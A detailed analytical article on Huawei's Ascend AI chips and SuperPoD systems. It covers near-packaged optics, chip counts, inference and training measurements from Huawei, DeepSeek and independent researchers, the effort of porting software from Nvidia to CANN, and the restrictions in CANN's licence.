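An electrical signal gets weaker as it travels through copper, and the loss grows with the speed of the link. Xu said in 2025 that copper cables can connect two cabinets at most. Light in a glass fibre reaches much farther, but each link needs a converter at both ends. In most data centres, the converters are modules that technicians plug into the edge of a server or switch, so the signal has to cross up to about a metre of copper before it becomes light.

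Near-packaged optics (NPO) shortens this stretch to a few centimetres by placing the converter next to the chip on the circuit board. Liao writes that a signal loses more than 20 decibels on a fully electrical path, so less than 1% of its power arrives. NPO removes 9 to 11 decibels of this loss, making the signal about ten times as strong when it arrives. The receiver then needs less circuitry to restore it, which saves electricity and time.

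Engineers can go further and put the converter in the same package as the chip, which is called co-packaged optics. Liao argues that this would remove only 3 more decibels of loss, doubling the signal's strength again, while NPO costs over 40% less. NPO converters are also separate parts, so a factory can test them individually and a technician can replace a faulty one without discarding the chip. The argument is reasonable, but Liao doesn't show how he calculated the cost difference, and his employer sells NPO.

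Huawei's converter is called Hi-ONE. In his September 2026 keynote, which Caijing published, Wang said that it has its own light source and carries 7.2 terabits per second. That is the capacity of nine ordinary 800-gigabit-per-second modules. Wang called it the first NPO product in mass production. Huawei has proposed an NPO standard to the OIF, an industry body for optical networks.

The first machine with these converters will be the Ascend 960 SuperPoD, which has up to 4,096 chips and contains 5,500 Hi-ONE units. TechNode's English report *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) says these units replace 40,000 800-gigabit modules, but Caijing's Chinese text gives the number as 48,000. The Chinese figure fits better because the 5,500 units together carry 39,600 terabits per second, as much as 49,500 of the 800-gigabit modules. The 40,000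 is probably a translation error.

Huawei's claim that the change saves more than 550 kilowatts is also plausible with 48,000 modules, which works out to 11.5 watts per module. At a typical 15 watts each, 48,000 ordinary modules would draw 720 kilowatts. That leaves up to 170 kilowatts for the Hi-ONE units, or 31 watts each, compared with 135 watts for nine ordinary modules. With 40,000 modules, only 9 watts would remain for each Hi-ONE, which is hardly enough for a converter of this capacity with its own laser.

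The saving is modest relative to the machine's total power draw. If each chip draws 1.6 kilowatts, as in the Atlas 950 cabinet, 4,096 chips would draw about 6.4 megawatts. The 550 kilowatts saved would then be roughly 8% of what the machine would need with ordinary modules, or less if the faster chips draw more power.

Copper remains in use for short distances. If half of the Hi-ONE units are next to the NPUs and half are at the other end of the fibres, they give each NPU about 0.6 terabytes per second in each direction. The 960DT's links carry 1.1, so nearly half of the bandwidth would still be electrical. This agrees with *华为在2026全联接大会发布昇腾960超节点，采用NPO技术* (杨, 2026), which describes a design principle of using copper for near connections and light for distant ones.

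Wang also said the machine would run twice as long between faults and be available 99.8% of the time, which allows about 17 hours of downtime a year. Optical links cause most of the network faults in a large cluster, so having fewer converters should mean fewer failures. However, a Hi-ONE that fails completely removes nine times as much capacity as a failed ordinary module, so the network must have enough spare routes to make up for the lost capacity until someone replaces the part.

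### From 15,488 chips to 4,096

A year before Wang's keynote, Huawei (2025) announced the Atlas 960 SuperPoD for this generation of chips, with 15,488 NPUs, about four times as many as the 2026 machine. Xu planned for it to fill 220 cabinets and cover 2,200 square metres, and said Huawei would keep pushing the limits of size.

| | Atlas 950, as announced in 2025 | Atlas 960, as announced in 2025 | Ascend 960 SuperPoD, as announced in 2026 |
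|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum number of chips | 8,192 | 15,488 | 4,096 |
| Speed in FP8 | 8 exaflops | 30 exaflops | 8 exaflops |
| HBM | 1,152 TB | 4,460 TB | about 1,000 TB |
| Link bandwidth | 16.3 PB/s | 34 PB/s | 9 PB/s (calculated) |
| Planned for | Fourth quarter of 2026 | Fourth quarter of 2027 | Fourth quarter of 2027 |

At 2 petaflops and 288 gigabytes per chip, the 2026 totals for 4,096 chips are 8.2 exaflops and 1,180 terabytes. Huawei had promised almost exactly the same totals for the full Atlas 950, which was to have twice as many chips and arrive a year earlier. If Huawei delivers the Atlas 950 with only 1,024 chips, the new machine will still be a big advance, with four times as many chips and more than eight times the computing speed.

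董 reports that an air-cooled system will follow the chip in the third quarter of 2027 and a liquid-cooled one in the fourth. 杨 says the version with 4,096 chips is entirely liquid-cooled, so despite the chip's earlier date, it should arrive in the fourth quarter, when Huawei had planned to release the original Atlas 960.

Wang's keynote gives no reason for the smaller maximum. One possible explanation is that few customers would gain much from more than 4,096 chips in one machine. A machine of that size holds two of the 2,048-chip groups that share tensor and context traffic in Liao's example. A copy of the model would need two such machines, which would exchange only pipeline traffic, 0.1% of the total. A smaller machine also has fewer cables and fewer parts that can stop a job, and it requires fewer chips from Huawei's limited supply.

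Developers who need more chips can connect several machines. 杨 reports that two layers of switches can link up to 512,000 chips, or 125 full machines, and that an additional network arrangement raises the limit to a million. A million chips would fill 245 of the new machines but only 65 Atlas 960s, so more of the traffic would have to travel between machines.

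## What has been measured on these machines?

Most of the detailed measurements come from Huawei's older SuperPoD, which has 384 Ascend 910C chips. Huawei sells it as the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD and calls it CloudMatrix384 in its cloud business. For the Ascend 950, one customer has published production figures and one research firm has tested a single chip. Nobody seems to have published measurements of an Atlas 950 with 1,024 chips, let alone 8,192.

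| Date | Machine | Who measured | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | CloudMatrix384 (910C) | Huawei and SiliconFlow | Running DeepSeek-R1 |
| August 2025 | CloudMatrix384 (910C) | Huawei | Running DeepSeek models |
| September 2026 | Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD (910C) | Zhejiang University and Huawei | Training |
| October 2026 | A single Ascend 950PR | SemiAnalysis | Memory reads |
| December 2026 | A SuperPoD with the Ascend 950DT | DeepSeek | Running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |

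The 910C combines two dies, or pieces of silicon, in one package. Researchers often count dies, so papers may list the same machine as having 384 or 768 processors, and a speed per die is half the speed per chip. The package has 128 gigabytes of memory and reads it at 3.2 terabytes per second, according to *SMC-AI* (2026), a paper on simulating atoms with these chips.

### Running DeepSeek-R1 on the older machine

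*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers from Huawei and SiliconFlow, a Chinese AI company, ran the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-R1. They divided the machine into a pool of chips for prefill, a pool of chips for decode, and a pool of memory that stores the KV cache from earlier requests. Every chip can fetch from this memory over UnifiedBus at the same speed, so the software can send a returning user to any free chip instead of the one that handled the earlier conversation. An operator can also enlarge one pool without changing the others.

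The engineers stored most of the model in INT8, a format for 8-bit whole numbers. Ascend chips of that generation can't calculate in FP8, and *ENEC* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes this limit for the related 910B2. The conversion did little harm, as the INT8 model never scored more than 0.73 points below DeepSeek's own online service on any of 16 standard tests.

In decode, the speed depends on how long users are willing to wait for each token. The table shows the results for 4,096-token prompts.

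| Limit per token | Conversations per chip | Measured time per token | Tokens per second per user | Tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 96 | 49.4 ms | 20 | 1,943 |
| 30 ms | 24 | 24.6 ms | 41 | 974 |
| 15 ms | 8 | 14.9 ms | 67 | 538 |

To make each answer a little over three times as fast, the operator has to serve one-twelfth as many people at once and lose 72% of the chip's output. A supplier who advertises both the highest output and the shortest wait is therefore describing two different settings.

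In each pass, the model produces one token and guesses the next, and the following pass checks the guess. These speeds also depend on Zuo and colleagues' assumption that 70% of the guesses would be right, which gives an average of 1.7 tokens per pass. If only half were right, the 1,943 tokens per second would fall to about 1,710.

For prefill, the abstract gives 6,688 tokens per second per chip, a projection that assumes work is spread perfectly evenly across the model's experts. With the software's normal distribution of work, the chip reached 5,655, about 10% less than the paper's figure for an Nvidia H100 with its normal settings. The 5,655 figure is the better one for a buyer to plan with.

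The paper also reports a rare direct test of the fast network. The prefill chips fetched stored KV cache over either UnifiedBus or the data centre's ordinary network, with the rest of the setup unchanged. UnifiedBus made prefill up to 1.52 times as fast. Storing the cache helped even more, making prefill 2.28 times as fast as without a cache and cutting the wait for the first token by 59% when 90% of a prompt matched earlier text.

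Expert traffic scaled less well. In an isolated test, sending tokens to their experts took 116 microseconds among 8 dies and 152 among 256, while the bandwidth per die fell from 71 to 54 gigabytes per second. This matters for a machine that is supposed to grow to thousands of chips, and Zuo and colleagues call it a bottleneck that they leave for future work.

### What 2,400 tokens per second assumes

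Two months later, *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) reported 2,400 tokens per second per chip at about 50 milliseconds per token. The paper is by Huawei's team for xDeepServe, the software its cloud business uses to run models for customers.

The test used 144 chips with two dies each, and each die handled 60 conversations at once. Each pass took 93 milliseconds, followed by a 2-millisecond gap. About 90% of the guessed tokens were right, so each pass yielded an average of 1.9 tokens per conversation, or one every 50 milliseconds. Each chip ran 120 conversations at 20 tokens per second each, for a total of 2,400 tokens per second. Together, the 144 chips generated about 345,000 tokens per second.

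Conditions in this test were much more controlled than in daily operation. Every prompt and every answer had about 2,000 tokens, and the software ignored the model's signal that an answer was complete. All prompts went through prefill before any decoding began, so no new requests interrupted decoding. The model always chose the most likely next token, which probably made its guesses more accurate. If 70% of the guesses were correct, as Zuo and colleagues assumed, a token would take 56 milliseconds and the chip would generate about 2,150 tokens per second.

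The result is still believable, because Zuo and colleagues measured 2,360 tokens per second with prompts of similar length, though with much shorter answers. Both teams work for Huawei, so this checks consistency but does not independently confirm the result.

The xDeepServe test also shows that hundreds of processors lose time waiting for each other. Sending tokens to the experts and collecting the results took about 36% of the time. The two steps averaged 234 and 312 microseconds, compared with about 150 each in Zuo and colleagues' isolated test on a similar number of dies. In real operation, a die that finishes early has to wait for the slowest one. The longest collection step took 2,939 microseconds, almost 18 times as long as the shortest.

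The team then used all 384 chips for decode, with 480 dies for attention (the part of the model that relates each token to earlier text) and 288 for the experts. It again reports 2,400 tokens per second per chip, now with 46,080 conversations at once, while other servers handled prefill. If this holds, going from 144 chips to 384 did not reduce the speed per chip. But the team explains the time per token by adding up the times of the individual steps, so it may not have timed the whole process.

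A more realistic test used 128 chips, half for prefill and half for decode. Prompts ranged from almost nothing to 64,000 tokens and averaged 13,000, while answers averaged 2,100. Users waited 900 milliseconds for the first token and 34.8 milliseconds for each later one, meeting Huawei's targets of 2 seconds and 35 milliseconds. The paper doesn't give the number of users in this test, the figure a buyer would most want.

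Huawei also runs prefill on older 910B servers outside the SuperPoD, because that phase hardly benefits from the fast network. An organisation could do the same and buy tightly connected chips only for decode.

### From tokens per second to users

Suppose a company has all 384 chips of the older machine, and its users send 2,000-token prompts and receive 2,000-token answers. The calculation below uses 2,400 tokens per second for decode, from xDeepServe, and 5,655 for prefill, from Zuo and colleagues.

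| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations per decode chip | 2,400 / 20 | 120 |
| Time to write an answer | 2,000 / 20 | 100 seconds |
| Answers per decode chip | 120 / 100 | 1.2 per second |
| Prompt tokens needed per decode chip | 1.2 × 2,000 | 2,400 per second |
| Division of the 384 chips | 5,655 to 2,400 | 269 for decode, 115 for prefill |
| Conversations at once | 269 × 120 | 32,280 |

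If each user asks one question every ten minutes and demand is perfectly steady, a sixth of users are receiving an answer at any moment, so the machine could serve about 194,000 users. If peak demand is three times the average, that number falls to about 65,000.

Long prompts reduce the number of conversations much further. At 13,000 tokens, the average in Huawei's realistic test, 282 of the 384 chips would have to work on prefill. The other 102 could handle 12,240 conversations, which is optimistic because longer texts use more memory and slow down decode. If 90% of each prompt were already in the cache and prefill sped up 2.28 times, the number would rise to about 20,800.

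Speed involves a similar tradeoff, because each chip can handle fewer conversations when responses must be faster. At the 15-millisecond limit, each chip handles only 8, so 384 chips used only for decoding would serve 3,072 at once.

### Training on the older machine

*HyperParallel-FSDP* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) reports the most detailed training measurements. Most of the team works for Huawei and the rest for Zhejiang University. They tested their software for fully sharded data parallelism in four configurations.

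| Model | Dies | Baseline | Time per step, baseline | Time per step, new software | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16 | The same software with extra checks | 6.24 s | 6.07 s | Not reported |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16 | PyTorch FSDP2 | 3.72 s | 2.61 s | Not reported |
| A dense model of about 7 billion parameters | 128 | Megatron | 6.19 s | 4.61 s | 48.0%, up from 35.7% |
| A mixture-of-experts model with 505 billion parameters | 768 | None | – | 7.47 s | 19.1% |

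PyTorch and Megatron are widely used training software. The extra checks in the first configuration verify that every piece of data is where it should be. They took up 2.9% of the time in the test shown and 7% when the chips worked on smaller portions of data.

The share of peak, which engineers call model FLOPs utilisation, compares the arithmetic that the model requires with the most the chips could do:

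share of peak = operations per token × tokens per second / peak operations per second

Sun and colleagues count the pass that calculates the corrections as twice the work of the pass that makes the prediction. They count only the experts that a token uses and the earlier tokens it can refer back to.

For the largest model, the machine processed 421,400 tokens per second, or 549 per die. The training log recorded 67.4 teraflops per die, which is 19.1% of the peak of 353 teraflops. At that rate, each token took about 123 billion operations.

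Sun and colleagues worked out that peak from their training logs, not from a data sheet. Zuo and colleagues' figures imply about 1,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the whole two-die chip. If 16-bit arithmetic runs at half that speed, as is usual, the peak would be about 376 teraflops per die, and the shares would fall from 48.0% to 45.1% and from 19.1% to 17.9%.

The share for the 505-billion-parameter model is low partly because of how the work was counted. To save memory, the software discarded intermediate results in 47 of the 51 layers and recalculated them later. The formula excludes this repeated work. If the log did too, the chips were actually calculating at about 25% of their peak.

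Even with a SuperPoD's fast network, the chips spent another 31.4% of the time waiting for communication that did not overlap with computation. Expert traffic took 19.5% of the total time, the step that updates the parameters took 7.8%, and collecting the sharded parameters took only 2.9%. The network isn't the whole problem, because the share would have risen only to about 28% if communication had taken no time. DeepSeek reached about 43% when it trained V3 on Nvidia chips, although laboratories count the operations somewhat differently.

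Speed depends substantially on the software. On the same hardware, the new software processed 42% more tokens per second than PyTorch and 34% more than Megatron. Some of the lead over PyTorch may come from different settings, because the new software fetched parameters one layer ahead and the PyTorch version did not.

The training also seems to have worked correctly. In a run of 1,000 steps, the model's errors followed those of the Megatron run almost exactly, and no step failed. However, that run lasted only 77 minutes, and the measurement of the 505-billion-parameter model covers 21 steps, less than three minutes. That measurement used 384 chips, the number in a single SuperPoD, so it probably didn't test the slower links between SuperPoDs, for which Sun and colleagues designed much of their software.

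At the measured speed, the machine would process 36.4 billion tokens a day. A training run of 10 trillion tokens would take 275 days without interruptions, so a developer would need several such machines.

### The first figures for the Ascend 950

On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek released its software for running models on Ascend chips, along with figures from its online service. *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元* (赵, 2026) reports that the company runs V4.1 Flash on a machine called "950DT-PC16 UBL128". The name may refer to 128 chips joined by UnifiedBus.

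Half of requests received their first token within 277 milliseconds, and 90% within 459 milliseconds. Each conversation then ran at 138 tokens per second, or 7.2 milliseconds per token. If George's target of 10 milliseconds in Sandton referred to the time per token, DeepSeek's service meets it, but the older machine missed it even at its fastest published setting.

According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026), the 138 tokens per second is the speed of a single conversation, and a card handles many conversations at once. The headline, however, presents the figure as the output of one card.

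The wait for the first token was short even though the average prompt had 98,440 tokens, because an average of 97.2% of each prompt was already cached. The chips had to process only about 2,760 new tokens, which would take one card 106 milliseconds at the reported speed of 26,030 new tokens per second per card. Without the cache, it would take at least 3.8 seconds. 凤凰网科技 also gives a prefill speed of 929,600 tokens per second, but this includes the cached tokens, which the chip didn't have to recalculate.

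DeepSeek also reports that at 80% load and off-peak prices, each Ascend card brings in 117.9 yuan an hour, compared with 318.1 for a competing chip it doesn't name. 赵 infers that the rival is Nvidia's B200 or GB200. The Ascend card earns 37% as much, but the gap depends heavily on the number of users. At low load, a conversation on the Ascend chip reaches 332 tokens per second, 94% of the rival's speed, according to 中财网's *DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026), but its total output is only 33% of the rival's for prefill and 42% for decode. 钛媒体's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍* similarly puts the gap at 7% with 8 users and 64% with 256, so a trial with only a few users would greatly overstate how well the machine compares under heavy load.

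DeepSeek's attention routine reaches 425 teraflops in prefill and 372 in decode, or 98.5% and 86.1% of the chip's maximum. A complete model will run well below these rates because it also spends time on expert traffic and waiting.

These are the best figures available for the new chip. They come from a customer with real traffic, and they include a comparison that Huawei loses. DeepSeek isn't a neutral tester, though. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, SemiAnalysis, 2026) describes the relationship as a trade, since DeepSeek can't buy enough computing power elsewhere and Huawei needs a leading laboratory to show that its chips work.

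Shan and Patel also tested an Ascend 950PR with 28 cores. They timed chains of memory reads in which each read could start only after the previous one finished. A read took about 134 nanoseconds when up to 18 copies of the test ran at once, 182 with 56 copies, and 391 with 64. The last increase probably occurred because the chip has 56 vector cores (units for simpler arithmetic), so the remaining copies had to wait for a free core. The chip also drew 203 watts with no program running, so 64 idle chips like it would use about 13 kilowatts. These results help programmers, but they don't measure how fast the chip runs a model or how well many chips work together.

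ChinaTechNews also reports that each card in the 1,024-chip system Huawei planned to exhibit in Jinan runs models three times as fast as in a traditional server, and that hardware fails once every 300 hours in systems of about 1,000 chips. The article doesn't name the model or the server used for comparison, so the speed claim is of little use. It also doesn't explain how Huawei arrived at the 300 hours.

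### What carries over to the Atlas 950

The 950DT isn't simply a faster 910C. In 8-bit arithmetic, the version in the Atlas 950 cabinet is actually slower.

| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950DT in the Atlas 950 cabinet |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit speed | 1.5 petaflops equivalent (INT8) | 0.92 petaflops (FP8) |
| Memory | 128 GB | 96 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.2 TB/s | 4 TB/s |
| Chips per machine | 384 | 1,024 on sale, 8,192 announced |

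The 950DT's higher memory bandwidth could make decode up to 25% faster per chip, although its smaller memory leaves less room for conversations. Prefill could be almost 40% slower at the same precision. Calculating in FP4 would make up for this if the model remained accurate enough. These estimates can't be checked against DeepSeek's 26,030 tokens per second, because V4.1 Flash is a different model from the one Zuo and colleagues tested.

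The serving results carry over fairly well to a larger machine because an operator doesn't need to spread one copy of a model over all 8,192 chips. The full Atlas 950 would fit 56 groups of 144 chips, the group size in the xDeepServe test, and each group could serve its own users. DeepSeek's service also shows that the 950DT works in daily operation.

Training is different because a single job may need the whole machine. The Atlas 950 has 8,192 chips, more than 21 times as many as the 384 used in the largest measured run. The share of peak performance fell from 48% on 64 chips to 19% on 384, but the models were so different that the drop is weak evidence about the effect of size. Switches connect all the chips in CloudMatrix384 at equal speed, while the Atlas 950 probably uses direct links inside each cabinet and switches between cabinets. Measurements of expert traffic on CloudMatrix384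 therefore don't predict its speed on the Atlas 950.

Reliability is the most uncertain part. Tao notes that when Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,000 processors, the job stopped 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a system with 1,000 chips would stop about every 50 hours. Huawei's figure for a system that size is 300 hours, which would be six times better. But that figure covers only hardware failures, and Meta's interruptions may also have had other causes. Even at Huawei's rate, a machine with 8,192 chips would have a failure about every 37 hours, or 35 in 54 days.

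Joining chips more tightly doesn't stop them from failing and can make a failure worse, though Tao presents Meta's interruptions as a limit of ordinary clusters that Huawei's design overcomes. The xDeepServe paper warns that a single faulty device can halt a whole system when all the experts depend on each other. The xDeepServe software can now restart prefill and decode separately, continue with fewer chips, or repeat the last step after a brief network fault. The paper doesn't report how often it has to do this or how much time is lost.

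### Tests that would settle the matter

The most useful test would measure how long the machine takes to train a known model to a fixed level of quality. The share of peak performance shows how busy the chips were, but a busy machine can still take longer if it has slower chips or needs more training steps. Anyone could compare the training time with results from other machines, especially if the tester also published the electricity used.

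Huawei could then run the same job on 64, 1,024 and 8,192 chips. If 1,024 chips finished it 14 times as fast as 64, each chip would be 88% as efficient as in the smaller system. Repeating the test with slower links between the cabinets would show how much of the result comes from UnifiedBus.

A third test would have to last for weeks. The operator would record every interruption, including those caused by software faults, along with the time needed to restart and the work lost. Runs of 77 minutes are too short to provide this information, and the number of machines Huawei has sold doesn't provide it either.

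For organisations that only want to use models, an outside tester could send the machine a realistic mix of short and long prompts and add users until the answers became too slow. Results with and without cached text would be especially helpful, since few customers will match DeepSeek's 97% cache hit rate.

DeepSeek may provide some of this evidence. 赵 cites several sources that say the company will train its next large model on the next generation of Ascend chips. If DeepSeek publishes the training time and interruptions, outsiders will be able to judge a full training run on Huawei's hardware for the first time. However, that run may use the Ascend 960 rather than the machine Huawei is offering in South Africa.

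## How much work is it to run existing AI software on Ascend?

Most of the speed measurements come from teams at Huawei or DeepSeek that know the chips well and wrote software for them. A new customer usually starts with software for Nvidia's processors, and the work of moving it depends on how directly it controls the chip. An application that only sends questions to a model server needs little more than the new server's address. A model in standard PyTorch needs small changes and careful testing. Programs written in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, need rewriting.

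### The software between a model and the chip

Developers write most AI models in PyTorch, a Python library of operations such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Each operation needs a kernel, a small program that runs on the chip. CUDA and its libraries provide the kernels for Nvidia's processors, and CANN provides them for Ascend. An adapter named TorchNPU lets PyTorch call Ascend chips directly, according to Huawei's *torch-npu 2.14.0*.

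| Layer | On Nvidia | On Ascend |
|---|---|---|
| Serving engine | vLLM | vLLM with the vLLM Ascend plugin |
| Model code | PyTorch | PyTorch with TorchNPU |
| Kernel library and runtime | CUDA and its libraries | CANN |
| Collective operations | NCCL | HCCL, a part of CANN |
| Language for new kernels | CUDA C++ | Ascend C |

A request passes through all of these layers. vLLM, a widely used open-source serving engine, collects requests from many users and runs them through the model together. PyTorch works through the model one operation at a time. For each one, TorchNPU finds the matching CANN kernel, and CANN's runtime starts it on the chip. When several chips share a layer of the model, HCCL adds up their partial results. Starting each kernel separately takes time, so an engine can also record a long sequence of kernels and replay them together, a technique called graph capture.

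*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) points out that vLLM Ascend is a separate codebase that replaces large parts of vLLM. A feature that works in vLLM on Nvidia's chips may therefore be missing on Ascend or arrive several versions later.

### What carries over from Nvidia

| Existing software | Work needed for Ascend |
|---|---|
| An application that calls a model over a standard web interface | Change the server address |
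| An open model that vLLM Ascend supports | Download it, possibly in another number format, and test it |
| A model in standard PyTorch | Install TorchNPU, change the device name, replace unsupported operations |
| Kernels in Triton or TileLang | Recompile for Ascend, then correct and tune |
| Kernels in CUDA | Rewrite in Ascend C or another language for Ascend |

Popular open models are the easiest to run on Ascend. The April *Release Notes* (2026) for vLLM Ascend 0.18.0 list the GLM5 and Qwen3.x models as working "without any code modification", but mark both as experimental.

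CUDA kernels are the hard part to port because programmers have to do more themselves on Ascend. Nvidia's hardware handles much of the data fetching and the ordering of steps, while Ascend programmers have to write these out, according to *Adaptive Matrix Multiplication for Dynamic Shapes on Ascend NPUs* (2026). *AscendCraft* (2026) lists three stages in an Ascend C kernel. The programmer moves data from the chip's main memory into small buffers beside the computing units (CopyIn), runs the calculation (Compute), and moves the result back (CopyOut).

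The buffers are small, so the programmer also has to cut the data into tiles that fit and set up queues so that one tile loads while the chip works on another. *AgenticCANN* (2026) warns that even a small mistake in tile boundaries or the order of steps can stop a kernel from compiling or make it access the wrong memory.

Suppose a tile takes 3 microseconds to load and 2 to process. A kernel that finishes each tile before loading the next takes 500 microseconds for 100 tiles. A kernel that loads the next tile while processing the current one takes 302. Both give the right answer, so a correctness test wouldn't reveal that the first is slower than it needs to be.

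Triton and TileLang are languages that spare programmers many of these details, and both have versions for Ascend. They make porting easier but don't guarantee that the code will run fast. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a paper from China's Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, reports that Triton kernels on Ascend gave correct results but made poor use of the buffers.

That team had to tune much more than its Triton kernels. It was further training DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, on Huawei's older SuperPoD. The chips ran at 11.67% of their peak arithmetic speed with the open-source recipe the team started from, and at 34.22% after tuning. A job that takes 10 days on the tuned system would have taken 29 before tuning.

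The team measured a single training step, which started 206,503 kernels. Of these, 40,063 only converted numbers from one format to another. The slowest kernel calculated corrections for the model's attention layers. It took 17% of the computing time, but the arithmetic units were busy for less than a tenth of that time because the kernel mostly moved and looked up data.

To speed up training, the team split each attention layer across fewer chips, kept the running averages of earlier corrections in the CPUs' memory between updates, merged small kernels and rewrote slow ones. An AI agent helped with the rewriting by repeatedly changing a kernel, checking its results and measuring its speed. Such agents could greatly reduce the work of porting, though the team notes that agents have far more public code to learn from for CUDA than for Ascend.

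### Twelve patches for one server

In July 2026, Yu, a researcher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, published a rare detailed user's account of moving existing AI software to Ascend. The server had 16 Ascend 910 chips, each with 64 gigabytes of memory, and ran two jobs, both with versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| | Judge | Image model |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Score the answers of 20 language models for values and safety | Answer test questions about images |
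| Size of the model | About 300 GB, in 8-bit numbers | About 540 GB, in 16-bit numbers |
| Use of the 16 chips | Two groups of eight, serving different requests | One model in two pipeline stages of eight chips |
| Graph capture | On | Off |

Yu wrote twelve patches for vLLM Ascend to get the jobs working. Several of the errors appeared only after a successful start. The plugin reserved memory for one part of the attention calculation only for text models, so the image model started normally and crashed on its first real request. Another error made the model's answers wrong without causing a crash. When the first eight chips passed their results to the second eight, the plugin merged several streams of data that should have stayed separate. Huawei's standard setup for text models has only one pipeline stage, so it had never used this part of the code.

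Tensor parallelism, which splits each layer across chips, worked on at most eight chips because of how the model groups parts of its attention calculation. Eight of those chips have 512 gigabytes of memory, too little for the 540-gigabyte image model, so Yu had to add the second pipeline stage that exposed these errors. Eight of the new Ascend 950DT chips have at least 768 gigabytes, enough to hold the model in one stage.

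Yu turned off two features that speed up communication between chips because they failed with image input. The image model also ran without graph capture. For the judge, Yu tried having the model predict a token ahead, but found that the safest setup didn't use this. Huawei's speed tests did use it, so a customer who has to turn it off can't expect the same speed.

Under load, the chips sometimes stopped with an out-of-range memory address error, which ended the process. Yu couldn't find the cause because the fault lay inside compiled kernels and the logs contained little more than an error code. A separate program checked the server every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary. Yu doesn't report how often the chips failed, so the study can't show how much working time a customer would lose.

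The judge was also easy to overload. It worked best with about four streams of requests. With six or more, its total output fell and dozens of requests waited. Each stream must have sent many requests at once for that many to queue, so four streams doesn't mean four users.

Both jobs eventually ran. The image model answered 57.8% of 900 questions correctly on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with images, and 48.0% of 1,730 on the harder MMMU-Pro. These scores matched or exceeded those from the model's original software, which is good evidence that the repaired port worked, though an error that changes one answer in a hundred could still go undetected. Yu gives no comparison with the original software for the judge.

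### What the study can't tell a buyer

Yu acknowledges that the study covers one server, one line of software and two unusually demanding models, and that its speed figures are rough. The study includes no controlled comparison with Nvidia. The image model combines a vision component from Qwen with a language model from DeepSeek, so it might have needed some patches on Nvidia's chips too.

Yu also used an older series of vLLM Ascend, 0.13, whose final version came out on 6 February, more than two months before DeepSeek released V4. The plugin contained a file for V4, so someone had apparently added the model to this older series. A customer who starts with a later version should avoid some of the errors.

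Yu concludes that engineering, rather than hardware, accounts for most of the total cost of such a system. That may be true for one server running two difficult models, but Yu counts patches without giving working hours, salaries or the price of the machine. The same patches would also cost far less per chip in a data centre with a thousand identical servers.

### Later fixes and new faults

Developers have since worked on many of the weaknesses Yu found. vLLM Ascend added full support for DeepSeek V4 on 3 June 2026. Two weeks later, it extended that support to the Ascend 950 and fixed several errors in splitting V4 into pipeline stages. In July, it made speculative decoding work with graph capture for V4. The release notes don't show whether these changes would have made any of Yu's twelve patches unnecessary.

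Yu's software also lacked a compiler that merges PyTorch operations into faster kernels. Huawei (2026) presented such a compiler for Ascend in developer slides in April, so the gap was in the serving software rather than in everything Huawei offers.

However, the version of 20 July still had serious known faults. On both the older SuperPoD generation and the Ascend 950, DeepSeek V4 Pro could use more and more memory until the service failed. In one setup on the Ascend 950, a large Qwen model alternated between correct and incorrect answers. Another fault could make the server return an empty answer marked as successful. A program like Yu's, which only checks whether the server responds, might not notice this.

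Updates also create work. vLLM Ascend published four test versions between 3 June and 20 July. One removed a setting that users may have relied on, and another replaced a setting with two new ones. Each version requires specific versions of CANN and TorchNPU, so a company may have to update and retest everything together.

### DeepSeek's support for Ascend

DeepSeek is the best-known model developer to support Ascend. It released V4 on 24 April 2026 with "full support" from Huawei's chips, according to *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* (Gordon, 2026). The South China Morning Post reported that, within hours, Huawei said its whole SuperPoD range was "fully adapted" to running the model. Yu's experience suggests that such a promise covers the setups Huawei has tested but may not cover a customer's own variant.

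According to SemiAnalysis, V4 Pro ran very well on Nvidia's chips from the start with vLLM and a similar engine, SGLang. DeepSeek also favoured Nvidia at first in what it published. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a kernel that overlaps expert traffic with computation. DeepSeek tested the method on both Nvidia and Ascend chips but published only the CUDA version. On 1 December, seven months after V4, DeepSeek released software for Ascend, which gives other operators a much better starting point.

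DeepSeek also wrote most of V4's special kernels in TileLang, which should make them easier to port than CUDA code. DeepSeek still checks them against hand-written CUDA kernels, aiming for results that match to the last bit. A customer could use the same method to check a port to Ascend.

All of these promises concern running V4. The Shenzhen team's work shows that an organisation other than Huawei can also train it further on Ascend. The extra training raised V4-Pro's average score on planning and scheduling problems from 70.16% to 77.33%.

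### Is CANN open source?

Huawei announced in August 2025 that it would release CANN as open source. On 1 March 2026, Huawei (2026) said it had "fully open-sourced" CANN and that CANN supports PyTorch, Triton, TileLang and vLLM.

Developers can read and change the code, which helps when a kernel fails for no obvious reason. But the licence for CANN's graph engine, Huawei's *CANN Open Software License Agreement Version 2.0*, restricts how they can use it. Open-source licences normally allow use for any purpose, while this one allows people to develop software with the code "solely for use in systems with Huawei AI Processors" or with CANN itself. A separate clause forbids using it to develop software for other companies' processors.

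Huawei can also revoke the licence if a user breaks the terms or sues anyone over a claim that CANN infringes the user's intellectual property. The user must then delete the software and everything derived from it. A company that depends on CANN should have a lawyer read these terms, and should check each component's licence because they may differ. The ready-made packages that most customers will install come under Huawei's enterprise licence instead, according to the company's *Installing the NPU Driver, Firmware, and CANN*.

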